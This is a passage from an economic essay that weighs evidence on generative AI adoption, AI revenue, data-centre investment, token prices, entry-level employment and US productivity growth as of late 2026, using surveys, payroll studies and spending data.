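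The August figures were all lower than those for the spring. The share of workers using generative AI fell by more than four points from 45 percent in May. With about 3,500 workers in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall, but summer holidays might have contributed. But Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, reports a different poll in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. That poll includes personal use, so both results could be right if existing users were turning to AI more often outside work.

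Use can also be broad across occupations but shallow within them. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI's help by at least half of the people who perform them. Even in some computing jobs where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the work.

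AI companies' own usage reports describe tasks in more detail. Anthropic's first Economic Index, published in 2025, found that software development and writing made up about half of the use of its Claude models. Such reports cannot show how many workers never use AI, and companies usually do not know a user's occupation. A request to tidy up a letter could come from a lawyer, a nurse or a student. The working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that analyses of chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share.

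Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses Anthropic's logs to make a distinction that most surveys don't, between *automation*, where people hand over a whole task, and *augmentation*, where they work on it together with AI. This distinction will matter more as AI improves. An employee who used to spend two hours a day working with AI may hand over the whole task and spend only ten minutes, so a survey of hours would record less use even though AI was doing more of the work.

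One way to look for AI working without people is to check when it runs. If agents worked around the clock, a seventh of their use, or 14.3 percent, would fall on Sunday. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) measured Sunday's share of the tokens that Ramp's customers used. (Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and bill use.) The share fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of card payments.

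Round-the-clock agents accounted for at most 44 percent of tokens, a ceiling that assumes no employee used AI on Sundays. If employees did 5 percent of their own AI use on Sundays, the agents' share would have been 14 percent. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The data support "start" better than "supervise", because an agent that someone starts on a workday and then ignores looks the same in these figures as one that a person watches.

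Ramp has shifted its attention to spending per employee, another measure of depth. In October 2026, the median firm in its data spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI. Firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and those in the top 1 percent spent $10,200, which is more than many employees earn in a month.

### What AI companies' revenue shows

Steady revenue from companies that renew their AI contracts is good evidence that the product does useful work, because these customers have seen what it does and decided to pay again. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, the revenue of firms that produce AI models was a noticeable part of the US software industry's output.

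Rapid growth that lasted unusually long would be stronger evidence. Most successful startups grow explosively for a short time and then slow down, partly because few keep finding products as successful as their first. If an AI company with $100 billion in revenue were still more than doubling it every year, either existing models would have far more uses than people had realised, or the company would be turning each advance in AI into something new that customers wanted. Either would suggest that a transformation was closer.

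Recent payments by businesses have grown much more slowly than that. Revenue has to grow 5.9 percent a month to double in a year. Kharazian found that spending on tokens by Ramp's customers grew 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic in October 2026. Over a year, those rates would compound to about 28 and 6 percent. This is one month's data from one payment company's US customers, and it leaves out consumer subscriptions, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue could be growing faster.

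An AI company's revenue can also overstate what AI is worth to the people who use it, because some of the money comes from investors. Suppose a startup raises $10 million from investors, spends $4 million of it on an AI company's models, and sells the resulting coding assistant to businesses for $1 million. The AI company books $4 million in revenue, but the businesses have shown only that the assistant is worth $1 million to them. If investors stop funding the startup, the other $3 million disappears. Revenue can also depend on investors when an AI company sells to another AI company or charges less than its service costs to run.

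Ramp's data suggest this is a real risk. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of that 1 percent are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support is the main exception, as its share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

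Figures for such a small group of firms are also volatile. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending per employee in the top 1 percent fell 9.7 percent in August, to $7,205. Two months later it was $10,200. Ramp had also raised its July estimate from about $7,400 to $8,000 as late transactions arrived. A better test would follow the same customers for a year or two, leave out those that depend on investors' money, and check whether the rest spend more at prices that cover the seller's costs.

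### Data centres and GDP

Investment figures show what companies expect to earn from AI, not whether it is useful. They also measure AI spending imprecisely. Soto and colleagues point out that the capital spending of the large cloud companies includes much besides AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's physical assets, which also include warehouses. But the companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them, so their reported spending can also understate the total.

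Even a huge building programme may add little to GDP, because GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, with $35 million going to American construction work and $65 million to imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $65 million of imports, so GDP rises by $35 million.

Soto and colleagues apply this reasoning to the national accounts. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Apart from a small correction for compounding, each category's contribution to annualised GDP growth is

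*w* × share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth in the quarter.

For investment, *w* is 1. For imports, the accounts do not separate the computers that firms buy from those that households buy, so the researchers set *w* to the share of capital goods, such as machinery, in all imports of capital and consumer goods. They treat exports the same way.

If investment in computers is 1 percent of GDP and grows 10 percent in a quarter, it adds 0.4 percentage points to annualised growth. If imports of computers are also 1 percent of GDP and grow 10 percent, and *w* is 0.6, they subtract 0.24 points, leaving a net gain of 0.16. But if firms had bought all the imported computers, *w* should have been 1, and the net gain would have been zero.

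Soto and colleagues found that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but in quarters when imports jumped, the imports offset much of that contribution. The categories are also broad. Software includes programs unrelated to AI, and power facilities include lines that serve ordinary factories.

Data-centre spending also contributes to GDP growth only while that spending is rising. Suppose that, after subtracting imports, the building programme has raised US GDP by 0.3 percent, or $90 billion in a $30 trillion economy. If spending then levelled off, GDP would stay $90 billion higher, but the programme would stop adding to growth.

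### Chip, memory and token prices

Firms will hand over more work to AI as it gets cheaper compared with labour, so its costs are a leading indicator of use. The price of leading AI chips has fallen steeply for a given amount of computing power, but memory has become more expensive. Soto and colleagues suggest tracking memory prices through South Korea's export prices, because two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Carollo and colleagues found that memory and software prices had risen enough to lift overall US inflation. Expensive memory shows that demand has outrun supply, but that demand could come from buyers who expect too much of AI.

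Token prices are closer to what users pay. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell 41 percent in about six months, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68. Kharazian reported a further 21 percent fall in one month that autumn.

These figures are hard to interpret without adjusting for quality, since a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens. Suppose an older model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 4 million on a task and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $8. A newer model costs $3 per million but uses only 1 million and succeeds 90 percent of the time, so each success costs $3.33. The cost per success has fallen by more than half even though the price per token has tripled.

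The average price per token can also fall without any price changing, if users switch to cheaper models. In Ramp's data, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. If advanced models cost $2 per million tokens and standard ones $0.40, that shift alone would lower the average by about 10 percent. The most useful index would track the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, including the cost of checking the results.

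Falling prices also mean that use can grow much faster than spending. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65 percent in October. If the 21 percent fall in price applied to the same purchases, they used about 29 percent more tokens. The amount of useful work AI did may not have grown as much, because an agent can use many tokens on a failed attempt.

### Patterns that favour each hypothesis

An investment boom would look most likely if data-centre spending kept rising while use per customer stalled despite price cuts. AI revenue's dependence on a few venture-backed customers and the August dip in use at work both fit that pattern, but the apparent growth in token use does not.

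If AI is an ordinary technology, we should see slow progress on most measures at once as it spreads from engineers to one department after another. The rise of about seven points in the Census figure over a year fits this well, as does the growth in spending on customer support.

If a transformation has begun, typical firms should start to catch up with today's heaviest users within a few years. More AI should run at weekends, and people might spend fewer hours with it as they hand over whole jobs. So far, Sunday's share of use has been falling, which counts against a transformation.

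The median firm's spending per employee will help distinguish between the last two hypotheses. It rose by 93 cents in October, or 6 percent. The median firm would take 70 years to reach the $801 that the top tenth now spend if its spending kept rising by 93 cents a month, but five and a half years if it kept rising by 6 percent a month. By October 2028, it would be spending about $39 per employee in the first case and about $67 in the second.

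## Looking for effects in jobs and industries

If AI takes over part of a firm's work, the firm needs fewer hours of labor per unit of output. Whether it then employs fewer people depends on how much more it sells, and many other things affect employment at the same time. Economists therefore start with small groups of workers whose jobs AI should affect most, and compare them with similar workers whose jobs it should barely affect.

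### Why the first effects may be hard to see

A large effect on a small group can fail to show up in national figures. In US payroll records that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of jobs in November 2022, and a little over half of them worked in the occupations most exposed to AI. If employment among these exposed young workers fell by 11 percent, total employment would fall by less than half a percent, which a few months of ordinary growth could hide.

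The effects should also reach hiring before they reach existing staff, because firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual staff turnover in US call centres at 30 to 45 percent. Suppose a centre has 1,000 staff, 350 of whom leave each year. If AI lets it manage with 900, it can hire 250 replacements instead of 350. Hiring then falls by 29 percent and employment by 10 percent, without layoffs.

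Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI would miss slower hiring. The unemployment rate might miss it too, since a graduate who settles for a job in a shop is still employed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects in the United States may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

### The standard comparison

Most studies compare occupations in three ways at once: exposed with unexposed, before with after, and young workers with older ones. Suppose employment changed as follows in the three years after firms began using chatbots:

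| | Young workers | Older workers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | −6% | +2% |
| Unexposed occupations | +3% | +3% |
| Gap | −9 points | −1 point |

The estimated effect on young workers is the difference between the two gaps:

(−6 − 3) − (2 − 3) = −8 points.

Subtracting the unexposed group removes anything that affected all young workers, such as a weak economy. Subtracting the older workers' gap removes anything that affected exposed occupations at every age, such as a fall in demand for accounting.

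The estimate measures AI's effect only under several assumptions:

- Without AI, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations would have changed equally for young and older workers. A freeze on graduate recruitment that affected only offices would break this assumption.
- AI did not change employment in the comparison groups. If graduates who could not find office work went to warehouses, and accounted for two of the three points of growth there, the correct estimate would be −6.
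- The exposure scores put occupations in the right groups. A review from Brookings points out that the available scores disagree. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it.
- The gap was steady before AI arrived, and the researchers chose the right starting date.
- The data follow the whole market. If young programmers left large firms in the sample for startups outside it, the study would record a loss that never happened.

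Even then, −8 is a relative figure, so it does not show that AI destroyed 8 percent of young people's jobs. The result would be the same if AI had not affected those jobs and had created 8 percent more for experienced staff.

### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study of this kind. It uses monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while it rose about 10 percent in the other three groups. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace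 with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent.

Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, while for people aged 35 to 40 there was no difference. Total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth grew about 4 percent. Young workers were leaving exposed jobs less often than before, so their shortfall came from reduced hiring, as the call-centre example would predict.

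The decline also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure automation and augmentation in each occupation. Employment of young workers fell about 10 percent for each additional standard deviation of automation, but there was no similar fall for augmentation. One possible reason is that AI can reproduce *codified* knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and manuals, but not the *tacit* knowledge they pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge.

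The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the figures every month. In its October 2026 release, employment of young software developers and customer service representatives had fallen a lot since 2022, while employment of older people in the same occupations had grown. Among home health aides, who do little work that AI can do, employment had grown fastest in the youngest group. There were also faint signs of a gap among workers up to age 34. If the gap keeps spreading to older workers, that will be stronger evidence of a broad change than an even larger gap among 22-year-olds.

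Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as patterns, not as proof of what AI caused, and give three reasons for caution:

- *Education.* Occupations with many graduates are more exposed to AI. Adjusting for that halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it falls from 19 to 6, which could be chance.
- *Earlier trends.* Exposed occupations were already moving differently during the pandemic. With the fullest set of adjustments in an earlier version of the study, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so the first year or more of it probably had other causes.
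- *National data.* For 2022–24, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and its margin of error included zero.

The adjustment for education could be too strong. If AI is good at what colleges teach, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, so damage to college education during the pandemic cannot explain all of it.

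The payroll data and the national survey differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. In those sectors, exposed young workers fell slightly behind in the payroll data but moved far ahead in the survey, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the survey result. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The decline therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole.

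### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the fall should be largest at the firms that use it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tested this with US résumés and job advertisements. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopters also removed tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior staff, which is hard to explain by a general slump in hiring. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that already planned to cut junior posts may have been keener to try it.

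Humlum and Vestergaard ran a similar test in Denmark, where government registers record people's jobs and earnings. They found the same pattern by age, with young workers in exposed occupations falling behind. But the pattern was no stronger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI than at those that did not.

The Danish result is the hardest to explain for anyone who blames AI, because it shows the same decline but does not link it to AI. AI could still be the cause. Employees may use AI whether or not their employer encourages it. Firms that have not adopted AI may delay hiring because they expect to adopt it soon, or may lose customers to rivals that already have. Each of these would hide a real effect, but each needs its own evidence. Encouragement is also a weak measure of use, and a better test would compare workplaces by the share of tasks they hand over to AI.

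Differences between American states offer some support for the view that AI is reducing young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most for their size, and that the fall was smallest where Claude use was lowest. But states with heavy AI use tend to have large technology industries, so they may also have been more vulnerable to a slump in technology hiring.

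The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the whole US workforce using the monthly Current Population Survey, finds little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. The result held in a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations. This is good evidence against mass displacement but much weaker evidence against an effect on young workers, because the survey has too few people of each age in each occupation to measure such an effect reliably.

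Brookings considers the research inconclusive overall and claims about harm to particular groups premature. Its review notes that the mix of occupations in the US has changed about as fast since ChatGPT's release as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. It also warns that researchers and journalists can see AI doing parts of their own jobs, which could influence what they write. The review relied on the 2025 version of the payroll study, and the gap has since widened. But its main objection still applies, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI.

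### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI started falling that year, before ChatGPT's release, and thought interest rates fitted the timing better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that rates do not explain why entry-level workers suffered more than others. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When the researchers adjusted for that sensitivity, the 18-point gap barely changed, and it kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much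 higher rates hurt software companies.

Pandemic over-hiring is a plausible cause of the early decline. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services have lost jobs since late 2022 even as their output grew. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes this partly to companies correcting their over-hiring and partly to automation. A correction should stop once employment is back on its old path. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier gain, so a correction could explain them but not the other 17.

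A tax change that took effect in 2022 also stopped US companies from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. A startup that took in $1 million and spent it all on programmers had previously owed no tax on profits, but was now taxed as if it had made a profit. This could have discouraged companies from hiring programmers. But it should have had little effect on jobs outside computing, such as receptionists, and the gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing occupations. It shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

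Offshoring and remote work are harder to rule out. Jobs that people can do from home can often move to another country, and new recruits may learn less when they work apart from their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could account for the decline in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found a decline linked to AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. In the payroll data, exposed young workers also fell behind in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

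None of the four explanations accounts for the whole pattern, and AI probably contributed to the part that came after 2023. The decline is weak evidence that a transformation has begun, since an ordinary technology could also reduce entry-level hiring in a few occupations. The likelihood ratio for transformative AI over an ordinary technology is therefore close to 1 for now. It would rise if the gap spread quickly to experienced workers and to industries that don't rely mainly on office work.

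### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to change, because the work is repetitive, takes place in text or speech, and is already priced per call. A forum post, *Where will call center workers go*, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 when a person handles it and pennies when AI does. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that employment worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The company has compared employment at the end of each quarter with a year earlier since 2009, and only eight of the 70 comparisons showed a fall, all in the last two years.

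Official figures for the United States show a similar decline. According to Contact Center Pipeline, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. But in the Philippines, where foreign companies send much of this work, an industry association reports that staff numbers rose 4 percent to 1.68 million (Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). That is about 65,000 more jobs, over half the number the United States has lost since 2023. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) also finds that Philippine outsourcing is still growing, though entry-level jobs are the weak point.

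Some American jobs may have moved abroad. But offshoring cannot explain a worldwide decline, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila still counts in the global total. This makes Revelio's global figures a better test for AI's effect on jobs than any one country's, provided they cover poorer countries as well as rich ones.

AI may be causing some of the offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. An American company might use AI to translate for agents in the Philippines, and then close its call centre at home. The lost jobs would look like offshoring in American data, while the jobs added in the Philippines would look like evidence that AI does not threaten jobs.

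The technology has also disappointed some early users. According to the forum post, several well-known companies dismissed their call-centre staff but soon rehired people, partly because customers strongly prefer to talk to a person. A single announcement of job cuts is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks the company's headcount a year later.

Hiring figures need the same care, because a fall in hiring points to lost jobs only if employment falls too. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that the AI assistant that made call-centre staff 14 percent more productive helped novices most, raising their productivity by about 34 percent. Fewer agents also quit. If annual departures at the call centre with 1,000 staff fell from 350 to 300, it would need to hire 14 percent fewer people to keep the same number of staff.

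The gain for novices makes the payroll results more surprising, since a tool that helps beginners most should make them more attractive to employers. But this may be true only while AI assists people. Once AI can handle simple problems alone, employers no longer need beginners for those problems, and experienced staff handle the harder ones.

### Writing, software and radiology

Freelance writing and translation could react to AI faster than salaried work, because clients pay by the piece and can stop ordering without dismissing anyone. In an experiment described by Rinehart, ChatGPT cut the time 453 college-educated workers spent on writing tasks by about 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent. If clients ordered the same number of texts, writers would need about 40 percent fewer hours to produce them.

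Job counts would show very little of this. Suppose a translator used to translate 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word, and earned $250. She now corrects 5,000 words of machine translation a day at 4 cents a word, and earns $200. A survey would count one translator both before and after the change, although she handles twice as many words and earns a fifth less. The extra work may come from new clients. Few eBay sellers would have paid a translator to translate their listings, but an early AI tool that did so raised international exports by 17.5 percent, according to research reported by Fortune.

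If AI makes software cheaper to produce, companies could either employ fewer programmers or order more software. Three randomised experiments at large companies found that developers with an AI assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks, so demand for software would have to grow by about 26 percent to keep all developers employed. The payroll records suggest that demand has grown enough to maintain employment for experienced developers but not for new ones.

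Radiology is the standard example of a profession that AI was supposed to eliminate. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Ten years later, demand for radiologists has held up. Reading images is only part of the job, which also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures, and hospitals can order more scans when each takes less time. The number of staff an employer needs changes by a factor of

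(1 − share of time saved per case) × (1 + growth in cases).

Suppose radiologists spend 40 percent of their time reading images and AI halves it. Each case then takes 20 percent less time. If the number of cases grows 25 percent, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If it doesn't grow, the hospital needs 20 percent fewer. Anyone who predicts what AI will do to a profession needs to estimate both the time it saves and the change in the amount of work, and Hinton's prediction covered only the time saved.

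### What pay, prices and volume add

Employment in a profession can fall for several reasons, but the reasons have different effects on how much work gets done, what it costs and what it pays. The table gives rough expectations:

| What happened | Jobs | Volume of work | Price to customers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Down | Steady or up | Down | Steady or down |
| AI helps workers, and customers buy more | Steady or up | Up | Down | Steady or up |
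| Customers want less | Down | Down | Steady or down | Steady or down |
| Fewer people enter the profession | Down | Steady or down | Up | Up |

Jobs fall in three of the four rows, so a researcher cannot tell those three apart from job counts alone. The volume of output can be used to tell the first row from the third. If a translation agency employs fewer people but delivers more words at a lower price, weak demand is a poor explanation for the job losses.

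Pay data have so far provided little evidence of AI's effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employers rarely cut salaries, so an effect may take years to appear. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The effect on employment and pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it does the simple parts of an accountant's job, the remaining work needs more expertise, so firms may employ fewer accountants and pay them more. If it does the difficult parts, more people can do what remains, and pay may fall.

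Average pay can also rise just because employers have stopped hiring beginners. If a firm has five programmers on $80,000 and five on $120,000, the average is $100,000. If the five lower-paid programmers leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to $120,000, but nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at pay for people who stayed with the same employer and for new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure.

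### Falling computer science enrolment

Fewer students are enrolling in computer science at US universities. This is a sign of what students expect, not evidence that AI has displaced programmers. Someone who starts a degree in 2026 is guessing what the job market will be like in 2030, and may base the guess on news stories about AI or on an older friend's failure to find a job. Students would make the same choice if the stories were wrong, so enrolment can fall long before AI displaces programmers, or even if it never does.

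The fall also means that fewer computer science graduates will look for work from about 2030, so employment of young programmers may drop even if companies want as many as before. Researchers using payroll data could mistake that drop for a further effect of AI on entry-level hiring. Starting salaries could help them tell the difference, because salaries should rise if graduates have become scarce but stay flat or fall if employers want fewer of them.

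## Testing whether AI explains a rise in productivity

If AI lets firms produce more with the same staff, output per hour should rise. In US nonfarm businesses, it was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

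The release opens with a bigger number, 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. That is an annualised rate. Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent during the quarter, and would grow 4.9 percent over a year at that pace. About half of the year's growth came in that quarter. Quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, so the year-on-year figure is the better guide.

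Even the faster pace is close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The upturn would therefore not be a transformation even if AI had caused all of it, though a transformation could begin with an upturn like this.

Four tests help to show whether AI caused a rise in productivity. Did output itself speed up? Does the rise remain after adjusting for how hard firms work their staff and equipment? Did the industries most exposed to AI gain most? Did the rise begin after AI spread? In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026), Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, addresses the first three. He concludes that the upturn looks more like a routine adjustment in the labour market than a gain from technology.

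### Did output speed up?

Growth in output per hour can pick up because output grows faster or because hours grow more slowly. Imagine two parcel depots that have each been handling 2 percent more parcels a year with 1 percent more hours, so that parcels per hour rise about 1 percent:

- *Output grows faster.* The first depot buys better sorting software and wins new customers. It now handles 3 percent more parcels a year, still with 1 percent more hours.
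- *Hours grow more slowly.* The second depot stops replacing some of the people who leave. It still handles 2 percent more parcels a year, but with no extra hours.

Parcels per hour are now rising by about 2 percent a year at both depots. The second depot may have found a better way to work, or it may have started with too many staff.

The US economy resembles the second depot. According to CSIS, output per hour grew about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Output growth barely changed, but annual growth in labour input fell by about 1.3 percentage points. In the internet boom of 1995–2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year from its usual 3 percent. Luck thinks the present looks more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because firms had cut labour faster than output.

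The latest official figures show the same pattern. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.6 percent and hours rose 0.2 percent. Output had grown 2.7 percent a year since 2019, so its growth has not sped up. In the third quarter alone, output grew at an annualised 4.9 percent and hours were flat, but it would take several more quarters like that to pass this test.

Failing this test does not rule out AI. If customers don't want more of a product, labour-saving technology will reduce hours and leave output unchanged. Luck replies that growth in capital has slowed too, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in such technology unless much of that investment goes unrecorded, as proponents of the J-curve would argue.

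A survey of executives gives a different reason to doubt that AI is behind the slowdown in hours worked. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that firms' gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. Such gains should make output grow faster.

Hours might also grow slowly for other reasons. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to lower immigration and fewer temporary jobs. These can raise average productivity just by changing who works, much as average pay rises when a firm stops hiring beginners.

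### Does the rise survive an adjustment for effort?

A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals an hour with the same cooks and ovens. It has not become better at cooking, and the gain disappears if the customers do. Economists call the intensity with which firms use their staff and equipment *utilisation*. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from signs such as the hours that each employee works. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that removes it:

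adjusted TFP growth = measured TFP growth − growth in utilisation.

CSIS reports that adjusted total factor productivity grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew roughly 2.5 percent. Luck concludes that almost nothing is left of the apparent technology boom.

The comparison may understate how much of the rise will last, because output per hour also depends on equipment and skills. Suppose the capital share is 0.4, capital per hour grew 3 percent and labour quality grew 0.5 percent. Capital then contributed 1.2 percentage points of the 2.5 percent growth in output per hour, and labour quality contributed 0.3, which leaves 1 point of measured TFP growth. Utilisation would account for 0.93 of that point and adjusted TFP for the remaining 0.07. In this example, most of the growth would come from better-equipped and better-qualified workers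 and would remain when business slowed.

AI could be raising utilisation without making anyone more efficient. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November that data-centre building was adding to demand and inflation, and that productivity gains might come "in the future" (Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). A factory that makes cooling equipment for data centres might run its machines for longer to meet orders. Its measured productivity would rise because of AI, even though nobody in the factory used it, and would fall if the orders stopped. Such a rise would fit the investment boom hypothesis.

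The adjusted figure is good evidence that AI had not made the whole economy much more efficient by early 2026. It is weaker evidence against a small effect. If AI had added 0.3 points to TFP growth, a slightly bad year in farming or construction could have hidden it.

### Did AI-exposed industries gain most?

If AI were driving the upturn, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries where AI can do, or already does, the most work. The CSIS analysis tested six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries had a slowdown in the growth of hours worked after 2022, or which had faster productivity growth by 2024.

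Luck found a better predictor in *labour hoarding*, which is keeping more staff than current business requires. Many firms held on to workers through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. The industries that had kept the most surplus staff were the ones where growth in hours later slowed most, and this was still true after he allowed for each measure of AI exposure. If he is right, the gain should not last, since a firm can shed its surplus staff only once. (Some of the link could be an artefact. If the hoarding measure uses the same data on hours, an industry whose hours were overstated in 2021 would seem first to hoard workers and then to shed them.)

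The main weakness of the analysis is that its industry detail ends in 2024. Even in late 2025, only about 10 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. None of the three hypotheses predicts that such light use would have raised the productivity of whole industries a year earlier, so the absence of a link in the industry data barely helps to choose between them. It does show that AI is unlikely to have caused the first two years of the upturn.

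The Kansas City Fed's results at first seem to support AI as an explanation more strongly. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, an industry's productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster for every additional 10 percentage points of its firms that used AI. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

But that comparison uses growth rates, and testing whether AI explains the upturn requires comparing *changes* in growth rates. Productivity in the information sector grew fast long before chatbots, and information companies were also quick to adopt AI, so AI use and productivity growth would be correlated even if AI had no effect. When the Kansas City economists measured how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s, AI use explained less than 3 percent of the variation.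 Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than the information sector's, though manufacturers reported using AI less.

Soto and colleagues found much the same with three broad groups of industries. Productivity appeared to grow faster in the highly exposed group, but the trend in each group had been fairly steady. They suggest that a widening gap between the most and least exposed groups would be better evidence, provided the industries were not already diverging for other reasons.

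The upturn has also been narrow. The Kansas City Fed ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth since late 2022. The lowest-ranked industries, which together produce about 64 percent of the economy's value added, made no net contribution, so the rest accounted for all of the net gain. A new technology can produce this pattern in its early years, but so can unrelated gains in a few industries.

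### The information sector's 13.7 percent

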